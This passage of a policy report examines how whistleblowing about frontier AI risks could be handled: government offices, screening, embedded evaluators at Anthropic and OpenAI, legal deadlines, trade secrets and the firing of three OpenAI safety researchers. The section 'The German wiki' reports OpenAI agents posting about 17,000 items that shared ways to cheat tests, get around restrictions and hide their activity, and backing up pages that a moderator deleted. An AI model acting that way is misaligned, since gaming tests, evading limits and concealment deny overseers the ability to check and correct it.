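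A journalist can only ask for the records, but a government office can demand them if a statute gives it that power. In California, the office might argue that the omission broke SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. It should first order the company to preserve its records, then request those for every biology test from the spring, because a request for the April test alone would point to the few people who knew about it.

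The office will probably need more than documents, even when a company cooperates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with the company's help. For a pilot review in 2025, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. When it reviewed part of the February 2026 report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

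Giving reviewers access also creates risks. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. They recommend that companies vet reviewers, limit what each one can open and log the files they read.

The office needs an independent biologist to assess whether the model's answers would help an attacker, and an independent expert in AI test design to assess whether the scoring was sound. Neither should own shares in the company or its competitors. If the experts disagree about how dangerous the model is, the office can still find that the company withheld a valid result, and can report their disagreement alongside that finding.

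The office should reply to the tester. Ganz and Koch say that the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nobody will act, so they want agencies to have deadlines for replying. A reply also helps the investigation. If the office tells the tester that the April test used an old version of the model, she may know that her team repeated the test in May on the version the company released.

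A milder version of this problem arose with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

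The two descriptions in this case are similar, and no test result was left out. But METR could tell from the private version Anthropic gave it that the company was less sure than it sounded in public, and a member of the public could not. If a company left a result out of both versions, a reviewer relying on them would miss it too, and the tester who ran the test might be the only person willing to mention it.

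### Screening many reports

An office cannot investigate every report this thoroughly, so somebody has to decide which ones to pursue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it receives 200 reports in a year and a full investigation would confirm 10 of them. A generalist screener who forwards 80% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones would pass on 8 sound reports and 38 unsound ones. An expert who forwards 90% of the sound reports and 5% of the unsound ones would pass on 9 sound reports and about 10 unsound ones. The expert would therefore find slightly more of the sound reports and leave investigators with far fewer unsound ones.

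| Screener | Sound reports forwarded | Unsound reports forwarded | Total forwarded | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 8 of 10 | 38 of 190 | 46 | 17% |
| Expert | 9 of 10 | 9 or 10 of 190 | 18 or 19 | 49% |

The expert finds one more sound report and sends the investigators less than half as many cases. If each investigation takes one person six weeks, she saves them about 165 weeks of work, or more than three years.

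Nearly all of this saving comes from her ability to recognise unsound reports. A screener who, like her, forwarded 90% of sound reports but also forwarded 20% of unsound ones would send on 47 cases, slightly more than the generalist. This is a reason to hire people who know the ordinary explanations for an alarming result, such as a scoring error or an outdated version of the model. Someone who knows only that AI can be dangerous will be able to rule out few reports.

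The results also depend on how many of the reports are sound. If only 2 of the 200 were sound, an equally skilled expert would forward about 12 cases, and only 15% of them would be sound. Investigators should therefore expect most of their cases to turn out to be unsound, and an office should not treat a low success rate as proof that its whistleblowers are dishonest or its screeners incompetent.

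The expert still rejects one sound report in ten, which is a serious problem if that report concerns a possible catastrophe. A second expert could read everything the first one rejects. If she were equally accurate and her mistakes were independent of the first expert's, the office would forward about 28 cases in total and catch 9.9 of the 10 sound reports on average. In practice her mistakes would not be fully independent. The office would do better to pair people with different backgrounds, since two former employees of the same company may share its assumptions about what is normal.

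A real office would not know its error rates. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish anonymised figures on how many cases they receive, how long they take and how they end. These figures would show whether investigators were wasting time on unsound reports, but not how many sound reports the screeners had rejected. To learn that, the office would have to investigate a random sample of rejected reports. With one sound report among 180 or so rejected, it might take years to find any.

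### Finding people who can judge the claims

A small permanent staff with a panel of outside specialists is probably the cheapest way to give an agency the technical expertise that Ganz and Koch recommend. An agency that receives only a few sound reports a year could not keep a virologist, a security researcher and a training engineer busy, and it would struggle to match frontier companies' pay. But many of the best specialists have worked for those companies or hope to, so the agency would have to check for conflicts of interest in every case.

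Bullock and Arnold (2025) propose a dedicated government hotline or office in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that group's work. They argue that with such an office, companies would worry less about leaks of trade secrets, whistleblowers would know that somebody would use their information, and the state could respond faster. Without it, they expect no clear chain of command for processing a disclosure or getting it to decision-makers. One AI employee in a survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues "had no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government and believed that using them would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A well-known office with a published procedure would address the lack of knowledge, but only a law could address the concern about confidentiality.

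The office would fit best within the body that already receives incident reports from companies, because staff there could compare what a company told the state with what its employees say happened.

Experts who favour whistleblower protection may be assuming that a competent recipient exists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Depending on the type of risk, between 66% and 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would be effective. But the survey's premise was that every measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well protection works when the agency receiving reports lacks the expertise to understand them.

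### Anonymous advice before a report

Insiders would file fewer mistaken reports if they could ask a knowledgeable outsider first. AIWI's *Third Opinion* is a service for people at frontier companies who want to do this without revealing anything confidential. The insider submits a question through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. AIWI's staff help rephrase the question so that nobody can identify the person or the company, agree with the insider on which experts to ask, and pass the answers back. They delete the conversation after 21 days of inactivity and take no action without the insider's consent.

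AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at a fictional company and worries that it does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. AIWI helps him turn this into a more useful question about when a lab should publish and what leading labs have done before. Researchers answer over about three weeks, and Tom uses their answers to argue for a policy change at work.

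The tester with the missing result could ask an expert when it is normal to leave a test out of a safety report. The expert might mention outdated versions and scoring errors, which she could then look for in the test log. This makes sense because she has the records and the expert knows the field more broadly. Finding an innocent explanation would save the office an investigation, while ruling out the innocent explanations would make her report much stronger.

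The service's main limitation is that the experts never see the evidence, so they can tell her what would be worrying but not whether it happened. The more carefully she hides her identity, the more general her question becomes, which tends to make the answer more general too. AIWI does not promise a suitable expert or a correct answer, and admits that it cannot guarantee complete anonymity. Three weeks is also a long time if the company plans to release the model on Friday, though AIWI says it can try to speed things up.

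Lawyers may need similar help. AIWI says most organisations that support whistleblowers have no AI experts of their own, and it offers to provide some. A lawyer who has a technical adviser and can see confidential documents under legal privilege can test a claim more thoroughly than an expert who sees only an anonymous question.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since autumn 2026, some outsiders have been able to see the evidence directly. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that they could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

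In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms and would publish its risk assessments. The company reasoned that it could not publish all its safety information, because some would help attackers or competitors, but that an evaluator could examine the information and publish conclusions. According to EconoTimes, the six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

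This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier position. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under the older terms. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised employee-level access, but the pilot that OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a defined task for each of four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training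 in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares to contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the conditions of the pilot. Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They take no payment, but OpenAI must approve each staff member. OpenAI also decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. The staff may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which no outsider can test. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI declined.

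### Whether evaluators replace whistleblowers

If this system worked well, fewer employees would have to disclose confidential information. An evaluator who could read every test log would find the missing April result without the tester's help, understand it, and have permission to publish a conclusion. Evaluators could also find problems that no single employee had noticed, because they can look across teams.

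Critics doubt that evaluators are independent enough to do this. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, it has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors the way an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement. The criticism of METR's independence seems too strong as a verdict on its work, since METR publicly disputed the wording of Anthropic's August report. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority is harder to answer.

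Even fully independent evaluators would need insiders to tell them where to look. A frontier company produces far more records than six people can read. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators focus on verifying or falsifying the developer's specific safety claims. This makes the work manageable and the results easy to understand, but it also means the company's claims determine what evaluators examine. If the company has made no claim about a danger, an evaluator may have no reason to look for it until an employee brings it up.

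Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, but also warn that employees may censor themselves. OpenAI employees have particular reason for caution, because the company fired three safety researchers in October and one of them says the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

OpenAI's terms also limit what an evaluator can do with a tip. Apollo Research has six people working inside the company for four months. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

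This rule is defensible because it stops an evaluator from publishing office rumours, and a careful newspaper would also want confirmation. But it relies on the company to confirm accusations against itself, and the request might reveal which employee had talked. Suppose the tester told Apollo about the April result. Apollo could publish the result if it could find the test log using its existing access. If the log was outside that access and OpenAI refused to attest, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified claim.

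Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. The right helps because a reader who knows that an evaluator could not examine something will not mistake silence for approval. But it doesn't help an official who needs to know the result to decide whether to delay a release.

Embedded evaluators may also need to blow the whistle themselves. If a Transluce researcher found a grave danger in one of OpenAI's internal models, the agreement would forbid her to publish the finding. She could report it to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee. If they did nothing, she might have none of an employee's legal protection, even though she would know as much as any employee and be bound by a similar promise of secrecy.

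## Matching procedures to the speed of development

An official who takes six months to investigate a warning may finish after the company has released the model or replaced it with a stronger one. This could happen even if legislators had already written the right rules. How much the delay matters depends on the warning. If a tester finds, two weeks before a launch, that a model gives expert help with biological weapons, an official can prevent the harm by acting before the launch but can only limit it afterwards. If the company has let people download the model, it may be impossible to withdraw. But if the tester reports that the company fails to monitor some of the model's users, an answer after six months is still useful, because the next model will probably have the same gap in monitoring.

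Speed matters for other reasons if the company fires the whistleblower. A court can award lost pay long after everyone has stopped using the model. In the meantime she has no salary and can no longer see what the company is doing, and her colleagues see that they could be fired for speaking up. A law therefore needs separate timetables for investigating dangers and dealing with retaliation.

### Deadlines in current and proposed law

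The EU Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), gives a public authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six months in justified cases. Feedback means telling the whistleblower what the authority has done or plans to do, and why. An authority can therefore meet the deadline while its investigation is still open. Companies have the same deadlines for internal reports, without the extension.

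SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. It sets no deadline for finishing the investigation or for a state official to answer an employee who reports to the state instead. Ganz and Koch also recommend monthly updates, and point to the EU's time limits as a model for public bodies. But a monthly update is little use to a tester whose company will release the model in two weeks.

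The deadlines in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act apply only to retaliation claims. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a worker first complains to the Labor Department through the procedure in the aviation law AIR21, which has a 90-day limit for complaints. The department then has 60 days to investigate. If it hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she may sue in federal court, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. The lawsuit may itself take years. The bill gives workers years to file suit, but this may not help a worker who misses the 90-day deadline, because she has to complain to the department first.

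### How far AI moves in that time

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. If the trend continues, time horizons will be about ten times as long after a year.

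The table applies this formula to the deadlines above. It assumes that the company fires the worker on the day she reports the danger and that she complains to the Labor Department the same day.

| Time since the report | What the law provides | Time horizon compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | An EU authority acknowledges the report | 1.05 times |
| 1 month | A developer sends its first update under SB 53 | 1.2 times |
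| 60 days | The Labor Department finishes investigating the retaliation | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | An EU authority gives feedback | 1.8 times |
| 180 days | The worker may sue under the proposed federal act | 3.1 times |
| 6 months | An EU authority gives feedback in a case that justifies the extension | 3.2 times |

The best public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend continues, it would reach about 48 hours by the time an EU authority had to give feedback, and 84 hours by the time an American worker could sue.

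METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so the trend is better evidence about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. It also doesn't measure whether safeguards are improving. For both reasons, it doesn't show that AI becomes 3.1 times as dangerous in 180 days. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

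The trend shows that test results go out of date quickly. An official who establishes after six months that a model could not carry out a certain attack has learned little about its successor. This is a good reason to decide within days whether a release needs urgent attention, but a weaker reason to hurry the rest of the investigation. It has almost no bearing on how long a court should take to decide why a company fired someone.

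### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, began posting on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. They used it to share ways to cheat on tests, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts in total, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

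The public found out on 4 September, about four months after the activity began. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had discovered the posts in late August while searching the open internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Stan (2026) emphasises in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at such activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar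 wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer.

The effect of a faster route would have depended on when staff found out, which OpenAI did not reveal when it confirmed the episode. If they learned only in August, no whistleblower could have stopped the posts or the July Hugging Face breach. A prompt report could still have given the two representatives an answer and informed regulators and customers before OpenAI unveiled its Astra model, in the same week as the Reuters story. A later article, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), states that OpenAI had reportedly known for months. If that is right, an early warning might have led somebody to check for similar behaviour before July.

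The EU's feedback deadline would have come too late to matter. If an employee had told a European authority in mid-August, the authority would have had until mid-November to give feedback, ten weeks after the story came out. The authority could have started asking questions in the first week, but the directive would not have required it to.

An employee would have faced a bigger problem than delay, because OpenAI probably broke no rule by staying silent. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that American transparency laws did not cover these events. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting after a company becomes aware of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the deadlines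 as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki incident does not clearly fit either category, and the reports go to authorities, not to the public. OpenAI did send the EU a report about the wiki, but the European Commission would not say when it arrived.

Other cases have raised the same uncertainty. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that the act may not cover future incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, and that the act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. Clearer reporting duties would also help whistleblowers, who could then report a company's failure to report as a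 violation of law. To help someone in California, the duties would have to come from American law, because section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of EU law.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that OpenAI then aims to disclose the case within six business days if it is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties take longer. The wiki belonged to a third party, so OpenAI might have allowed itself this extra time. An employee whom reviewers overrule can appeal to senior leadership, but the appeal is little help if senior leaders want to wait.

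### Acting before the facts are settled

Regulators of drugs and aircraft often act on a danger long before they fully understand it. In the United States, a company testing a new drug has seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and 15 days to report other serious, unexpected reactions. Airlines must report accidents immediately. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. Accident investigators took another 17 months to determine the probable cause.

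SB 53 similarly shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, this duty applies to incidents, and a tester with an alarming result is usually trying to prevent one. SB 53 also gives no official the power to stop a release. The European Commission has more power. Its spokesman said in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

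An office that receives insiders' reports could borrow the aviation sequence. Within 48 hours, an expert would check whether a report named a specific danger, an upcoming release and checkable evidence. If it did, the office would demand the relevant test logs within a few days. Officials would consider seeking a delay to the release only if the logs supported the report.

Delaying a release automatically would be a mistake. The expert screener in the previous section's example forwarded nine or ten unsound reports a year. If every forwarded report held up a release by two weeks, the unsound ones would cause about 130 days of needless delay a year. Asking for test logs would burden a company much less and would expose many of the false alarms.

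A short deadline can also favour the company. If the company says that the dangerous result came from an older version of the model, an office with three days to decide may have to accept that claim, because repeating the test takes longer. The ordinary investigation should therefore stay open even if the office decides that there is no emergency.

### Temporary court orders

A fired employee can sometimes get help from a court before it decides her case. Ganz and Koch recommend that courts grant temporary orders when there is reasonable cause to believe an employer broke the whistleblower law, and keep them in force during any appeal. SB 53 already allows this for the employees it covers. Similarly, under the procedure that the federal bill borrows from aviation law, the Labor Department can order an employer to take a worker back if it finds reasonable cause, even while the employer contests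 the finding.

An order temporarily reinstating a whistleblower protects her job without delaying a model's release. If the order is mistaken, the company loses some months of salary and may risk giving secrets to someone it has good reason to distrust. A court could reduce that risk by ordering the company to pay her without restoring her access, but then she could not warn anyone about the next model. An order to stop a release could cost far more and would affect everyone waiting to use the product, so a judge should require stronger evidence for it than reasonable cause.

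### Going straight to the government

Telling a manager first is often the fastest option, because a manager can postpone a launch the same afternoon. But internal reporting wastes time if the managers already know about the danger and have decided to go ahead. Section 1102.5, SB 53, the federal bill and the EU directive all protect an employee who goes straight to the government, so AI workers do not need a special exception to do so. If legislators made internal reporting compulsory, AI workers would need an exception, at least for cases where the release would come before the company's deadline to reply.

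Faster procedures give employees more chances to time their reports to their own advantage. Ganz and Koch want the law to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes an employee within 90 days of the employee's protected report. That would make companies worry more about employees using safety complaints as leverage, particularly when a launch is close.

Companies test models shortly before releasing them, so testers often find problems then, and a report just before a release is not suspicious in itself. Companies can also misuse timing, by finishing tests so late that nobody could check a complaint before the release. Lawmakers could require companies to complete their tests for catastrophic risks at least two weeks before a release. Officials would then have time to look into many last-minute warnings without delaying it.

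## Choosing who may receive a disclosure

A tester who finds a dangerous result shortly before a release can take it to her manager, a government office, an outside evaluator or a newspaper. California's whistleblower statutes may protect her if she tells her manager or the government, but they do not protect her if she goes to an evaluator or a newspaper. Legislators have some reason to draw this line, because a warning about a model can reveal sensitive information that a warning about a forged invoice cannot.

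### What a disclosure can give away

LawAI defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. An employee who wrongly reveals one can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. When Saunders defended the 2024 open letter, he used a narrower definition that covered only what a competitor could use to copy a system. Under LawAI's definition, a company might argue that even a failed safety test is a trade secret, because competitors could save money by learning which safeguards don't work.

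Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recover the copy. But a whistleblower almost never needs to hand over the weights, because an official can test the model on the company's own computers. Lawmakers could therefore exclude weights from every protected disclosure with very little loss.

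Dangerous technical details are harder to deal with, because they are often the best evidence. Take the tester whose company's model completed 14 of 20 tasks involved in making a biological weapon. A biologist would have to read the model's answers to judge whether they would work, but those answers might also help an attacker. The score alone would help an attacker much less. But if the company has already released the model, an attacker could use the score to decide which model to try.

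### The gap in trade secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act grants immunity only for confidential disclosures made to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

Suppose the tester's evidence includes pages on how her company trained the model. She has immunity if she sends them to California's Attorney General because she suspects that the company has broken its published safety framework, but not if she sends them because the model is dangerous and she knows of no law that the release would break. SB 53 may stop the company from firing her for the second report, but a state statute cannot block a federal trade secrets claim, so the company could in principle still sue her.

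A lawyer can narrow the gap, because the tester only has to suspect a violation and may give a lawyer the documents to investigate whether there was one. But if her emails show that she was mainly worried about a biological attack, the company could use the word "solely" to argue that reporting a violation was not her only purpose.

The immunity covers individuals, not just employees, so an outside tester can use it. But it does not apply to disclosures to METR, a newspaper or a foreign regulator. It blocks only trade secret claims, so the company can still fire the whistleblower if no other law forbids it.

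Congress could close the gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public. The act applies to every industry, so this change would not require a law specific to AI.

### Managers and boards

A report to a manager carries the lowest risk of a leak, because the information stays inside the company. Section 1102.5 protects such a report if it concerns a suspected violation, and SB 53 also protects some warnings by safety staff about catastrophic danger. A manager can also postpone the release immediately, but may not want to.

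Two OpenAI employees reportedly tried this channel before the Hugging Face breach. Members of Congress, citing *New York Times* reporting, wrote in a letter that the two had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The warning looks sound in hindsight, because when OpenAI later replayed the events with new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

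A board can overrule executives if it hears about the problem. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to share internal reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. A quarter is too long to wait when a release is two weeks away, so employees also need a way to contact a director themselves.

Companies' published policies vary, and some companies have published none. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for offering few specific protections and for routing reports through the legal team, which would have to defend the company against the same complaints. OpenAI's compliance team now handles safety concerns, which removes the conflict of interest only if that team is independent of the company's lawyers.

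In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy, making it the second major AI company to do so. Karl Koch of AIWI welcomed the decision because neither a regulator nor a scandal had forced it. He also wanted to know whether Anthropic would publish figures on how many people used its internal channels and what became of their reports, which OpenAI had not committed to doing. Those figures would be more informative than the policy, since a company can promise careful handling and then dismiss every report. Meta and Alphabet did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. Another AI company, which Koch would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish these policies.

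### Government bodies

California's two statutes protect reports to different officials. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation to any government or law enforcement agency. SB 53 protects warnings of catastrophic danger only if they go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Its list omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state body that receives companies' incident reports. A tester who warned that office about a danger that broke no law could therefore lose the protection she would have had if she had warned the Attorney General. California could fix this by adding the office to the list.

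Some officials can force a company to produce evidence, but a member of Congress acting alone can only request it. Nolan reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI and Anthropic to release logs, and neither did. Casar called both companies' answers "insufficient" in replies that his office published.

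According to the letter that Constantin describes, OpenAI's 31 August answer also did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring. Either employee could have told Casar what to ask about. This is the main benefit of connecting insiders to officials, since an official with a subpoena may not know which records exist, and an employee who does know cannot compel anyone to produce them.

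Government offices can leak too. SB 53 reduces one risk by exempting covered employees' reports from California's public records law. LawAI recommends that Congress choose an agency experienced in handling AI security information. It also suggests that the law could protect only reports to a designated office. If taken literally, this would go too far, because it would remove protection from an employee who told her manager first, even though the manager might have solved the problem that day.

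### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

The position of outside evaluators is unsettled, as became clear when OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) recounts that on 1 September the news site The Information published an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, OpenAI's security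 team called the three researchers into meetings during September and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reportedly found that they had set their messages to him to disappear.

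The *Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking to The Information or any foul play in their dealings with METR. They wrote that their abrupt firing was making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

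By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not.

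OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had fired the three for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that the complaint was at least partly about their contact with the group. According to an internal memo, the company "strongly" agreed with the three's recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

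On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

Those questions are central to the dispute because OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or which rules they broke. Press reports also differ slightly, with Free Press Journal referring to model designs, while Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, since someone who fears retaliation has as much reason to use them as someone who is leaking secrets. Proof that the three discussed Astra with outsiders would not settle the dispute either, because an outsider could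 learn that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor without learning how to build the model.

Whichever side's account is right, Section 1102.5 probably does not protect what the three said to METR or Greenblatt, because neither METR nor Greenblatt is on its list of recipients. It might protect what they said inside the company, such as any warning to a manager that OpenAI was breaking its safety framework. They had campaigned internally to keep AI systems open to scrutiny, but a court might find a general campaign too vague to count as a report of a violation.

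In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. As thezvi's *OpenAI #8* retells his account, he had first redacted the confidential information, and the company objected only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028. If that account is right, an employee can be fired for sharing a document even after removing everything she thinks is secret.

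### Whether the law should protect reports to evaluators

In a post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that he thought the law probably should not protect them. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three because he did not know what they had shared.

There are good reasons for his view. Anyone can found a safety organisation, and a court would struggle to decide which ones should receive a company's secrets. A private group may have no legal duty to keep what it hears confidential. METR works with OpenAI and Anthropic, so its staff could unintentionally pass one company's ideas to the other. And voters cannot hold a private group to account if it handles a warning badly.

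The best reply is that some evaluators already have an official role. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face breach for six days. When Casar asked about the breach, OpenAI referred him to their assessments and other material, according to a follow-up letter published by his office. A company that offers Congress an evaluator's findings can hardly treat that evaluator as an ordinary outsider when an employee talks to it. These evaluators may also understand a warning that a government office lacks the expertise to assess.

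This reply is convincing for evaluators that a company has engaged, but much less so for a private chat with an individual researcher, even an expert one. Lawmakers could protect a confidential report to an engaged evaluator if it concerns the safety of the models or practices under review. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and the protection would not cover disclosing model weights. Employees like Korbak would then know that the company could not fire them for an honest conversation with METR merely because it disliked the tone.

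Lawmakers could adapt wording from finance. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to any "person working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, which arguably includes an outside auditor. Section 1102.5 refers to "another employee" with that authority, which excludes outside evaluators. California could change that wording for every industry, as it could with the danger standard.

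But the company would still decide who could receive a report, because it chooses its evaluators and can dismiss them. Employees of a company with no evaluators would gain nothing. A government list of approved evaluators would solve both problems, but officials would have to vet the evaluators and check that they kept secrets.

### The press and the public

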